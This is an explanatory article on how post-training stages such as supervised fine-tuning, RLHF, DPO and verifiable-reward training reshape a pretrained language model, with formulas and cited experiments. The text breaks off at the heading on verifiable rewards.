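# How post-training changes a chatbot that first learned to predict text

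## From predicting text to answering users

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train the model in two phases. In pretraining, the first and usually by far the larger phase, the model learns to predict the next piece of text throughout an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions or following instructions. Post-training, which includes all the later training that shapes how the model answers users, turns the base model into an assistant.

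After post-training, an assistant still writes its replies by predicting one small piece of text after another. Its behaviour is therefore easier to understand once you know how prediction works.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. The model uses all the text so far, called the context, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ministral 3, a family of small models from the French company Mistral, has a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, according to *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026).

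Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is simplified to four candidates: "all" (with a probability of 0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). To produce text, a program draws one of these at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the context and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This procedure is called sampling, and chatbots write every sentence this way. Even an unlucky draw stays in the context for everything that follows.

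Whoever runs the model can make the draws more or less adventurous by setting a number called the temperature, written τ. The network first gives each token a raw score u, and the probability of token i is then

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At τ = 1 the four words have the probabilities above. In the worked example that Jurafsky and Martin give, lowering τ to 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words are nearly level, between 0.23 and 0.27. Close to zero the program always takes the top token, and the text becomes generic and repetitive. Plain sampling at τ = 1 has the opposite defect, because the thousands of improbable tokens together have a fair chance of supplying something odd. Except at the lowest temperatures, then, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and any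 single output is one draw from a distribution.

### What pretraining minimises

During pretraining a program goes through the corpus position by position. At each one the model puts out its distribution, and the program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cost at that position is −log p, with the natural logarithm. The pretraining loss is the average of these costs over all T positions:

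L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t).

After each batch of text the program adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers L.

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, more than forty times the loss at 0.9. A passage of just those three tokens would have an average loss of 1.8. Because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the loss is very large when the model nearly rules out a token that then occurs.

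A model therefore minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies in the corpus, including where the corpus disagrees with itself. Suppose a phrase is followed by "Monday" in 70% of its occurrences and by "Tuesday" in the other 30%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Assigning 0.9 and 0.1 raises the loss to 0.76, and assigning 0.5 to each raises it to 0.69. A base model thus learns graded uncertainty during pretraining, at least to the extent that the training succeeds.

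The loss formula has no term for whether the output is true or useful to its reader. If 70% of the pages on some subject repeat a mistake, the loss is lowest when the model gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. A wrong date and an unexpected synonym add the same amount to the loss if the model gave them equally low probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin note that next-token training has no way to ensure that a model's output is correct.

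A model trained to predict text learns facts indirectly, because they help it predict. A model that has stored the author of *A Room of One's Own* or the square root of 4 will predict many sentences better than one that has not. The model picks up stereotypes for the same reason. In the textbook's example, "The professor said that", a corpus full of male professors teaches the model to expect "he".

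### One prompt, before and after

A base model can answer questions when the surrounding text makes an answer likely to come next. Given "Q: Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? A:", a good one will continue with "Charles" and then "Darwin", because the web has many question-and-answer lists in that form. Without that cue, it may continue with anything that tends to follow such words on a page. Early GPT models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this routinely. In a 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a 2022 case in which the prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog" and the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

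Newer base models still continue a prompt instead of answering it. For *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page, University of New Mexico staff ran the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on the same prompts. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.) When told to list three causes of World War I, the base version named none and instead produced text like that on a homework-help website: a line beginning "Asked by", a username with an ID number, timestamps from November 2013 and a heading for one answer. The staff had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.1, so this was not a rare result. The post-trained version organised its replies to the test prompts with headings, bold type and numbered lists.

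*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives another pair of responses, this time to the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued it with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and then mentioned John McCain, who was a senator at the time. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, wrote "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", added the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

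Both outputs name the right man. The fact was already in the base model, and post-training changed how the model responded to the prompt. The base model continued the prompt as if it were the start of a list of office-holders, while the assistant answered it as a question and then stopped.

A third pair of responses comes from *LLM Post-Training*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory (Simini, 2026). Asked for the capitals of France and Spain, a base model added a question about Japan, as a worksheet might, and then an answer key reading "London, Madrid, Tokyo". After fine-tuning, the model answered Paris and Madrid. The model may have known the capital of France before fine-tuning. One wrong answer key is poor evidence about the probability the base model gives to "Paris" in a context where the answer matters. Distinguishing missing knowledge from knowledge that a prompt fails to bring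 out takes measurements over many prompts.

Post-training generally makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers often measure prediction quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions on ordinary text and found that perplexity was more than 4 points higher for the chat version of Llama 2 7B and nearly 3 points higher for OLMo 7B after preference training. The post-trained versions did better on some material, especially conversational phrases. These models are old and small, so the figures will not carry over to current ones. Still, some decline is unsurprising once training stops penalizing a model for departing from the corpus.

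### The stages of post-training

Jurafsky and Martin give the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example prompts paired with good answers, usually computing the loss only on the answers. The model learns from these examples to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it.

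Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgements, then train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the assistant directly on the judged pairs.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and a program checks whether each answer is right. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed.

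The order is a convention, and developers depart from it freely. The recipes below come from Simini's lecture, except those for the two Ministral models, which come from Liu and colleagues. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning that may use more than one kind of reward.

| Model | Post-training stages, in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL |
| Qwen 3 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL |
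| Nemotron 3 | SFT, then RLVR together with RLHF |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, RL, DPO |

Ministral 3 Instruct, the version in the New Mexico comparison, thus had no RLVR. The reasoning version had preference training last because, as Liu and colleagues explain, models trained to solve hard problems often do worse in ordinary conversation. They used an online variant of DPO, in which the model being trained supplies the pairs of answers and a reward model ranks them, so RLHF and DPO are less distinct than their names suggest.

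The balance between the training stages has also shifted. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the early recipe standard, used about 10,000 example instructions and 100,000 preference comparisons by Lambert's count, and Tülu 3 used roughly a million of each two years later. Since then, developers have put more and more computing into RLVR. For Olmo 3.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took about 28 days on 224 processors, and its scores were still rising when the run ended. SFT still takes much less data and time than pretraining. Simini gives figures of around a million conversations and minutes or hours of work for SFT, compared with trillions of tokens and weeks or months for pretraining.

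### How a conversation becomes a text

All these stages need a way to present a conversation to a network that only continues text. They use a chat template, a short script that turns the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. The roles are usually the user, the assistant, and a "system" role for the developer's instructions, which the user may never see.

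In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the system instruction is to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts opening and closing markers around the instruction and around the question, then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn and leaves the rest blank. The likely continuation is a reply in the voice of a pirate, which the model generates token by token. When the model generates the closing marker, the program stops sampling. If the user asks something else, the program adds the new question to the transcript and passes the whole transcript through the model again.

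Since the markers rarely or never occur in ordinary web text, a base model may handle them badly. The RLHF Book reports that a small OLMo 2 base model, prompted through a template before any fine-tuning, rambles and produces malformed markers of its own. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an even worse result for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which returned gibberish. The experimenters therefore had to give the base model plain text and the post-trained model the template. On prompts about introspection, the word "experience" appeared at a rate of 15% in the base model and 35% in the post-trained model, but the experimenters acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the template. The New Mexico comparison also mixes these effects.

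The opposite difficulty is that many recent base models have already been trained on conversation. Older corpora included some, in question-and-answer pages, film subtitles and chat logs, but there is now more of it, and developers often add it deliberately. Many developers now insert a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training, with extra mathematics, code and long documents. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, a company's account of its own pipeline, describes using this stage to teach instruction following and reasoning, including the chat template, before any SFT, and likens this to what the makers of SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 did. Base models can also learn from text written by other chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out such text in the training data of base models like Llama and Mistral, and prefers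 OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example.

A base model may also pick up assistant behaviour from a teacher model. The Ministral base models learned partly by distillation, in which a small model imitates the output probabilities of a larger one. When Liu and colleagues used a post-trained teacher instead of a base one during pretraining, the small model was much better at mathematics and code and about as good on factual knowledge. A base model trained this way has imitated an assistant before its own post-training begins. Comparisons between "base" and "post-trained" versions of recent models therefore probably understate the effect of assistant-style training, and outsiders can seldom work out by how much.

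Even with that caution, the base model is the natural point of comparison for an assistant, and comparing the two raises three questions. What does each kind of post-training change in the distribution the model learned from text? What knowledge, ability and uncertainty persist from pretraining? When an assistant states a falsehood, or handles one prompt well and fails on a similar one, did the error come from the pretraining text, from the later training, or from how the prompt drew on what the model learned from them?

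## Fine-tuning on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss of pretraining and changes the data from web pages and books to example conversations. For a prompt x and an example answer y of n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1)),

where the sum usually runs over the answer alone. The model therefore learns to write answers and not the questions that users ask.

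The objective is still imitation, but of a different kind of writer. Jurafsky and Martin describe several sources of examples. Some come from volunteers: for a collection called Aya, 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 of them. Others come from older datasets of translations or quiz questions, which a template turns into instructions. Increasingly, language models write the examples. Whatever the source, the text now nearly always shows a request followed by a competent reply. (A later section considers whether the model thereby learns a character.)

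A large corpus of web text contains many continuations of a common phrase, whereas a fine-tuning set usually has one answer per prompt. Suppose the question is which country Lyon is in, the example answer is "France", and the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" (as in "Lyon is in France") 0.3. The loss on that token is 0.51, and training lowers it by moving probability from "Lyon" to "France", though both openings lead to a correct reply. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, point out that this loss gives no positive signal to any valid answer except the one in the data. A later section covers the effect on calibration.

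### The superficial alignment hypothesis

By 2023 some instruction datasets had millions of examples, but Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only 1,000 in *LIMA*. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples, without any preference training. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

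Zhou and colleagues' explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Their most persuasive evidence comes from longer chats. The 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in longer chats. After they added 30 example dialogues and fine-tuned again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught the model to converse from scratch, which suggests that it acquired much of that ability in pretraining.

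The main comparison is weaker evidence. It measured which answer people liked, and people may like a well-organised answer that is wrong.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a base model with its tuned version token by token to find what tuning had changed. The tuned model wrote an answer, always taking its top token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The rest mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", and clustered near the start of the answer. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices already included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length.

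If base and fine-tuned models differ mostly in style, a prompt might make up the difference. Lin and colleagues put three example exchanges and some general instructions, 1,011 tokens in all, before each question without changing the model's weights. With that prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 from AI judges, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) extended the comparison to other models on a standard chat benchmark and found that the prompted base models were competitive on the first turn but scored below the official tuned versions in all but two cases. They did significantly worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of one.

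The token counts have held up better in later work. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) extended the method to models that write out long chains of thought, and again found that most of the differing tokens were stylistic, often at the start of a sentence. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that after SFT on reasoning data, 78.9% of tokens were still the ones the base model ranked first, and only 5.5% fell outside its top three. Many of the shifted words, such as "requested", "grid" and "sequence", came from the wording of the training problems, which suggests that SFT also teaches a model surface patterns in its training data.

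But a few changed tokens can make a large difference. At every position in this test, the base model continues text that the tuned model has already written, so one different token at the start can change the whole answer and still count as a single shift.

### What more examples add

Mathematics problems show the limits of the hypothesis more clearly than chat does, because a program can check the answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The first model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it rated the first model's better in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%, favoring a chatty style even when the arithmetic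 was wrong.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type. Formatting errors nearly stopped declining after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept declining as more examples were added. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which converts the network's internal state into token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. Retraining only this layer can change the style of the output but not how the network combines the words it has read. The retrained model reproduced all of the chat model's gains on tests of safety and toxicity, about 78% of its gains in truthfulness and 58% of its gains in arithmetic.

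One of their examples shows both parts. The problem asks for the cost of several dozen pastries at different prices. The base model opened with a heading, added the three prices per dozen and answered $203. With the new last layer it began "To find the total cost", multiplied each price correctly, and then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got 694, which is right. A change of opening had improved the method, but the addition took something more. (The chat version had been through RLHF as well as SFT, so the result does not belong to SFT alone.)

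A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it never promised top scores from a handful of examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate it as a claim about information. Let θ be the weights of a pretrained model and P any program that uses them, including whatever prompt, training examples or weight changes it needs. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches δ:

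C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, this length is small once the pretrained weights are available. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper bound. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought accuracy on GSM8K to 72.2%. The pretrained models in the study started between 2.6% and 29.6%.

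A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not substantially improve on that even with their largest programs. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, their best score from the pretrained weights was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% from the post-trained weights, although the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

Pretraining gives a model most of what it needs to answer well, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few examples brings much of it out. On tasks with checkable answers, SFT teaches more than style and format. Developers can also use a little SFT to teach the form of an answer and then reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, as *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) did with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. A later section discusses whether such gains are new abilities.

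### When the example contains a fact the model lacks

An answer in the training set can be true and well written but still harmful for the chatbot to learn from. Researchers including Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg argued versions of this claim between 2021 and 2023.

1. The person or model that writes an example answer knows things the base model does not. Asked where Benedict is, the writer puts "Hubbard County", which is correct.
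2. The base model has not learned this. Its guesses include Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.
3. The loss falls when "Hubbard County" becomes more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model knew the fact beforehand.
4. Training can lower the loss by storing this one fact, or by making a definite answer more likely whenever the model has only a vague idea. The second change carries over to other questions.
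5. The tuned model will therefore tend to name a place when it has no good grounds for any.

Steps 1 to 3 follow from how SFT works. Step 4 is an empirical claim, and the argument depends on it. *PRISM* (2026) still gives this mismatch as a reason to soften the training targets or filter the data.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the first carefully controlled test. They took factual questions derived from Wikidata, such as who founded a company, and asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each one 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. If no answer was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

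The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. The test score of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, its score fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, while a model trained only on well-known facts went from 98.7% to 98.4%.

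Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same for unknown ones. The harm also reached kinds of question absent from the training data, though the coefficients there were less than half as large. Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model was learning to give ungrounded answers in general, as step 4 predicts.

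Their test mainly measured the loss of facts the model used to get right. The argument is about what a model does when it never knew the answer, so the test does not settle it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues looked for the cause of the loss. They first reproduced it in newer models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones, but held steady when the training set contained only known facts.

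Kaplan and colleagues next taught models invented facts about places with either plausible names, such as "Bergadena", or random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The plausible names did more damage as their number grew, while the random labels did almost none, even with a million new facts. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have made both kinds equally damaging. They conclude that the main cause is interference, in which a new fact about a city-like name disturbs what the network has stored about real cities.

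Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also suggest that training on new facts disrupts how the network retrieves known ones. They used invented biographies to control exactly what the model knew. When every training example of one type, such as people's university subjects, was new to the model, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The network also gave less weight to the person's name in the question. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the accuracy and much of the weight given to the name.

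These results count against imitation as the main cause of forgotten facts, but they have little bearing on the original worry about unfamiliar questions, where the evidence favours step 4. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples in training. This fits an experiment in which Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The resulting model declined 41% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything. However, the share of all test questions answered correctly fell from 43% to about 36%.

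Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data causes a milder loss of facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, and its accuracy on held-out facts fell by 2.6 points. When they added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution departs from that of an earlier snapshot, accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting level. Developers can also avoid some of the loss by choosing examples that match what the model learned in pretraining, as Meta's team did for Llama 3.

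### Drift and forgetting

SFT can also damage abilities unrelated to the facts in its examples. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, and tracked its score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test that was not part of the training.

| Training steps | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MATH accuracy | Loss on held-out answers | Loss on training answers |
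|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 48.1% | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 59.1% | 52.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 52.3% | 56.5% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 49.5% | 61.2% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 45.2% | 62.4% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between a changing model and fixed answers. As the model improves, it often has a correct solution that differs from the example in wording or method. It then assigns the example's tokens a low probability, so the loss is high and training changes the weights sharply to fit that one text. They cite the rise in held-out loss after step 1,000 as a sign of this mismatch. Their figures only partly fit this explanation. Held-out loss was lowest at step 1,000, but two-thirds of the drop in the science score had already happened by then, so stopping there would have avoided only the remaining third.

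The answers also became less varied. With 100 attempts at each MATH problem, the original model solved 62% of the problems at least once and the fine-tuned model solved 66%. This gain was much smaller than the 14-point gain on single attempts. Reinforcement learning on the same task raised the 100-attempt figure to 73.9%.

How far training moves the model from its starting point seems to matter a good deal. For any test scored from 0 to 1, Khan and colleagues prove that the average score cannot change by more than the average of √(2D), where D is the KL divergence, the distance measure used in the KL penalty. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 20 percentage points. This is only an upper limit, but in their experiments the methods that moved the model further also made it forget more. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*,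 found a related difference inside a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. After 29 steps, SFT had changed which internal features are active together more than one and a half times as much as DPO had. They tested mainly one small model and one recipe, and they do not claim that the model had begun to work differently.

Khan and colleagues found no less forgetting in the larger models they tried. SFT lowered the science score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 80.5% to 42.7%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.1% to 53.2%. These models were already finished assistants, and each run trained them on a narrow task, so a broad mixture of examples would probably do less harm. A low score may reflect answers in the wrong form as well as lost knowledge.

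Training on the model's own answers avoided most of the damage. In trajectory-mixed supervision, which Khan and colleagues propose, the model writes answers at ten points during a first SFT run. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on a mix of those answers and the outside examples, with the outside examples making up only a quarter. Llama's science score fell by 1 point instead of 31, with almost the same gain in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, in which the model also learns from answers it has just written, lowered the science score by 0.3 points.

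## Training on preferences and rewards

Pretraining and SFT both train a model to match text that somebody else wrote. In preference training and RLVR, the model instead writes its own whole answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this with a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers about it.

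In both cases the basic update raises the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x. SFT takes y from the dataset. Reinforcement learning draws y from the model itself and scales the update by the reward r. As *Sparsity Curse* (2026) sets out, the average reward J then rises fastest in the direction

∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x) ],

where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E for the average over answers the model writes. A correct answer in unusual words, which SFT would push down in favour of the example, now earns full credit. On the other hand, an answer that the model never writes earns nothing, however good it is. The reward is also usually one number for the whole answer, so a correct solution of a thousand tokens reinforces its useless steps along with the useful ones.

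### RLHF step by step

RLHF suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define. Lambert gives the example of explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program and collecting samples, while the other describes people building a special rocket and two astronauts coming home safely. Most readers would pick the second answer at once, but few could write a formula for what makes it better.

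*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. The company started from a version of GPT-3 that had already been through SFT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the data contained a good deal of disagreement.

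The next step is to turn these comparisons into a score for any answer. OpenAI removed the last layer of a fine-tuned model, the one that produces token scores, and trained the network to output a single number r instead. This reward model had 6 billion parameters. Its training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

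P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The loss is −log of the probability that the formula assigns to the contractor's choice. This is the same loss used in pretraining, but with two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary.

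The Bradley-Terry model also puts everybody's preferences on one scale. If 70% of raters prefer a short answer and 30% a long one, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0.85 in favour of the short one, and the scores don't show that a separate group preferred the long one. Reward models trained on some of the contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

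The assistant then trains on prompts that need no human labels, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the assistant's weights. (In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that acts.) Another network estimates what score to expect, and PPO makes an answer more likely if it scores above the estimate and less likely if it scores below.

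If the score were all that counted, the assistant could drift towards text unlike anything the contractors had compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity to maximise for each answer is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over the answers that π generates, is the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀). Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also helps keep the answers varied.

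The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. Scores on some public tests fell, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

### The optimum of reward minus KL

What would a model look like if this training succeeded completely? The answer has an exact formula. Take one prompt, and write π₀(y) for the starting probability of answer y and π(y) for the new one. The objective is

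J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Now define a candidate distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z.

Substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π = π\*. Under π\*, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

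The formula is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work in control theory, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Its consequences are easiest to read from the ratio between two answers:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio. A small β lets the reward override the starting model. For example, if the only rewarded answer has a reward of 1 and starts at 0.1%, it ends at 0.7% with β = 0.5 and at 96% with β = 0.1.

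An example shows how much the result depends on the grading. Suppose the starting model gives answer A, which is correct, 60% of the time, answer B 30% and "I don't know" 10%, and β is 0.5. A reward of 1 then multiplies an answer's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. A lenient grader gives 1 to any definite answer and 0 to "I don't know". The weights become 4.43, 2.22 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the middle column below. A strict grader gives 1 only to A.

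| Answer | Starting model | Any definite answer earns 1 | Only A earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 66% | 92% |
| B (wrong) | 30% | 33% | 6% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 1.5% | 2% |

Under the lenient grader, the model almost stops abstaining but learns nothing about which answer is right, so A is still exactly twice as likely as B. The strict grader teaches the model to prefer A, but abstention also falls because "I don't know" gets no more reward than a wrong answer. A's probability rises from 60% to 92% even though the grade is the only new evidence for A, which matters for calibration.

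The penalty keeps A's probability below 100%. Under the strict grader, the starting model has an objective value of 0.60. Putting all the probability on A would give the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.26, for a value of about 0.74. The distribution in the table has a higher value, 0.79.

### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. If every reward function has an optimal model, then a model can also stand in for the reward function that would make it optimal. The rearranged equation in the derivation gives that reward, except for the term β log Z, which nobody can compute because it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model, its starting point and a pair of answers,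 the preferred y₁ and the rejected y₂:

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ] − β log[ π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ] ).

DPO minimises this loss directly, as SFT minimises its own. It needs no separate reward model and generates no answers during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into repeating the word "when".

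"Direct Preference Optimization" used a default β of 0.1. At that setting, the odds between two answers must shift by a factor of about 22,000 before the formula implies a 73% preference. An answer may have hundreds of tokens, so changing each token's probability by a few percent is enough to produce that shift.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but RLHF scores new answers as the model changes, while ordinary DPO learns only from a fixed set of answer pairs. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. But Lambert, who has used DPO for several Tülu and Olmo models, credits it with about 80% or more of the final performance at far less expense.

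### RLVR: a program in place of the judge

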